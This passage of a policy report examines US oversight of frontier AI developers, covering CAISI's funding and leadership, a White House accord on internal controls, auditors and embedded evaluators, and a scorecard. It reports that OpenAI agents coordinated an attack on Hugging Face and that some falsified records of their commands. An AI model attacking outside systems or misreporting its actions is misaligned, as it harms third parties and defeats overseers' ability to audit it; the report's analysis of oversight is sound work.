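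But the company that stopped the tests in July had restarted them less than two weeks earlier, after finding a serious breach. OpenAI also decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume training. Developers can stop a dangerous model faster than any agency could, but an official who disagrees with a decision to restart has no routine way to overrule it. The Commerce Department might try sending another export-control letter, on the same disputed legal grounds it used against Anthropic.

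### CAISI's money and directors

A government that wants to question such decisions needs experts who can study the evidence. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. UK AISI's budget is about eight times as large. The models CAISI tests became much more capable over those three years, and testing a model on tasks that take hours costs more than asking it questions.

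Both parties in Congress have shown interest in giving CAISI more money. A House bill to make CAISI permanent would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes the centre needs closer to $100 million, which would be more than UK AISI receives. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed in July that CAISI could use more resources and said that private employers can easily outbid the government for specialists.

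CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026, the administration removed Collin Burns within days of hiring him. White House officials had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report relayed in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting director since. A developer considering a multi-year agreement can't know who will run the centre or with what priorities. Burns' removal may also discourage other candidates, since many people with experience of testing frontier models gained it at the companies that build them.

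CAISI has stopped publishing its test reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its staff were later asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. By contrast, the agency that crash-tests cars publishes its results, so car buyers can see when a model does badly.

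A small centre inside the Commerce Department may struggle to get other agencies to respond to a serious problem. Closeness to the White House could help with this, and might also bring money and prominence. For example, a direct line to the White House could have shortened CISA's wait for full access to Mythos Preview.

Whether CAISI's closeness to the White House helps depends on who can change its findings. If CAISI's scientists write the report and send the same text to the developer and the White House, political officials get the information early but can't soften it. If those officials see drafts first and decide what to release, outsiders can't tell whether a reassuring result has been edited. The halt in publishing makes it harder to rule out that officials control what is released, although CAISI may have stopped for security reasons or because it has too few staff.

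### The White House accord

On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the accord relies on companies to police themselves, whereas the June executive order provides for the government to examine models.

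Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they access computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator would each check that the controls worked, and an independent committee of the board would oversee the results.

The accord's coverage of training is useful because the agreements with CAISI focus on releases. A company that kept its promises would have monitored the July prototype even though it never planned to sell it. The accord also includes Meta and Nvidia, which are not among the five developers with announced CAISI testing agreements. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord.

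According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance. It doesn't name auditors or specify what they must test. The companies agreed to develop standards together, which could make audits consistent but also lets the companies set the standards they have to meet.

On 3 December, the administration and the companies agreed on dates for some of these promises. The White House statement, as reported by CNA, uses weaker wording for the board review than for the rest.

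| Deadline | Promise | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | "committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | "will aim to" |

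An outsider can check fairly easily whether a company has hired an auditor. The first audits may be less informative, because auditors could start a month before companies are required to have minimum standards to check. A board committee is not a guarantee either. OpenAI already had a board-level Safety and Security Committee when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The committee oversaw the investigation, but the staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June did not recognise how serious the warning was.

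### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor hired by a company can tell the government a lot if the company gives it the right access. To review the Hugging Face attack, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment for the review, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The team found that more than 1,200 supposedly separate agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents had also falsified records of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. An auditor who relied on summaries of those records might have missed the falsification.

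Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the team to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The review therefore excluded the June alert and the compromised server, and it did not establish when OpenAI first knew that its agents were misbehaving. An official would most need that date to judge whether OpenAI reported promptly. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, also complained that the reviewers could not question the prototype involved in 95% of the attack activity.

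Payment is therefore only part of the problem. METR worked for free, but OpenAI still controlled the dates, the access and some of the redactions. A paid auditor has another reason to be cautious, because the company can hire someone else next year. Public companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to common standards and can face penalties for a negligent audit. The accord provides no such standards or penalties.

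Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These embedded evaluators could have an advantage over visiting auditors. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June with access to security alerts could have questioned the decision to let the tests continue. Embedded evaluators could also see models the company never plans to release.

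They would need protection from the company to be useful to a government. An evaluator who sits with the staff every day may start to share their assumptions, and Associated Press points out that the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. Officials should ask both companies for three written terms:

- The evaluator can see any model in use, including research prototypes, and the original records of its actions.
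- The evaluator can report a serious danger to the government without the company's permission.
- The company has to tell the government if it restricts or dismisses an evaluator, and explain why.

Congress could make these terms binding by adding them to the FRONTIER Act's rules for licensed verification organisations.

Another option is assessors who don't depend on developers for money. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check how the government measures models' cyber capabilities. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work. But the Pentagon would choose them, and Anthropic has spent much of 2026 in court against the Pentagon. Anthropic might accept the centres' technical skill and still doubt their independence.

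A government testing centre is still necessary when companies have auditors. CAISI can use classified information, and it can compare models from rival developers, which a single company's auditor usually can't do. It could also repeat a sample of the auditors' tests. If its results differed, officials would learn something about the auditor as well as the model.

### Scorecard for the American arrangement

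The marks below are based on public evidence up to early December 2026. "Good" means the arrangement has usually produced the result officials need, "mixed" means it has done so for some developers or models, and "poor" means it has mostly failed or depends on things that could easily change. As in the study of the 2023 White House commitments, undisclosed work can't be counted.

| Question | Mark | Evidence | What would raise the mark |
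|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers are covered? | Mixed | CAISI has announced agreements with five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not Meta. The executive order's review doesn't reach models that stay inside a company. | An agreement with Meta, and coverage of internal models |
| How early does notice come? | Mixed | OpenAI and Anthropic briefed officials before major releases. The order allows up to 30 days of access before partners get a model but sets no minimum. | A minimum period, counted back from first internal use |
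| How deep does access go? | Good | Developers have often supplied versions without safeguards, and some have shared classifier scores. The evidence is much stronger for products than for internal models. | Access to research prototypes and full records of their actions |
| Do findings change releases? | Mixed | OpenAI fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. The limits on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 relied on pressure or export controls, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. | A published list of recommendations and developers' responses |
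| Do developers report bad news promptly? | Poor | OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already documented. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. | A short deadline that starts with the first internal alert |
| Can the testing body last? | Poor | CAISI has had the same $10 million budget for three years, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its results. | A founding law, a larger budget and a director with a fixed term |
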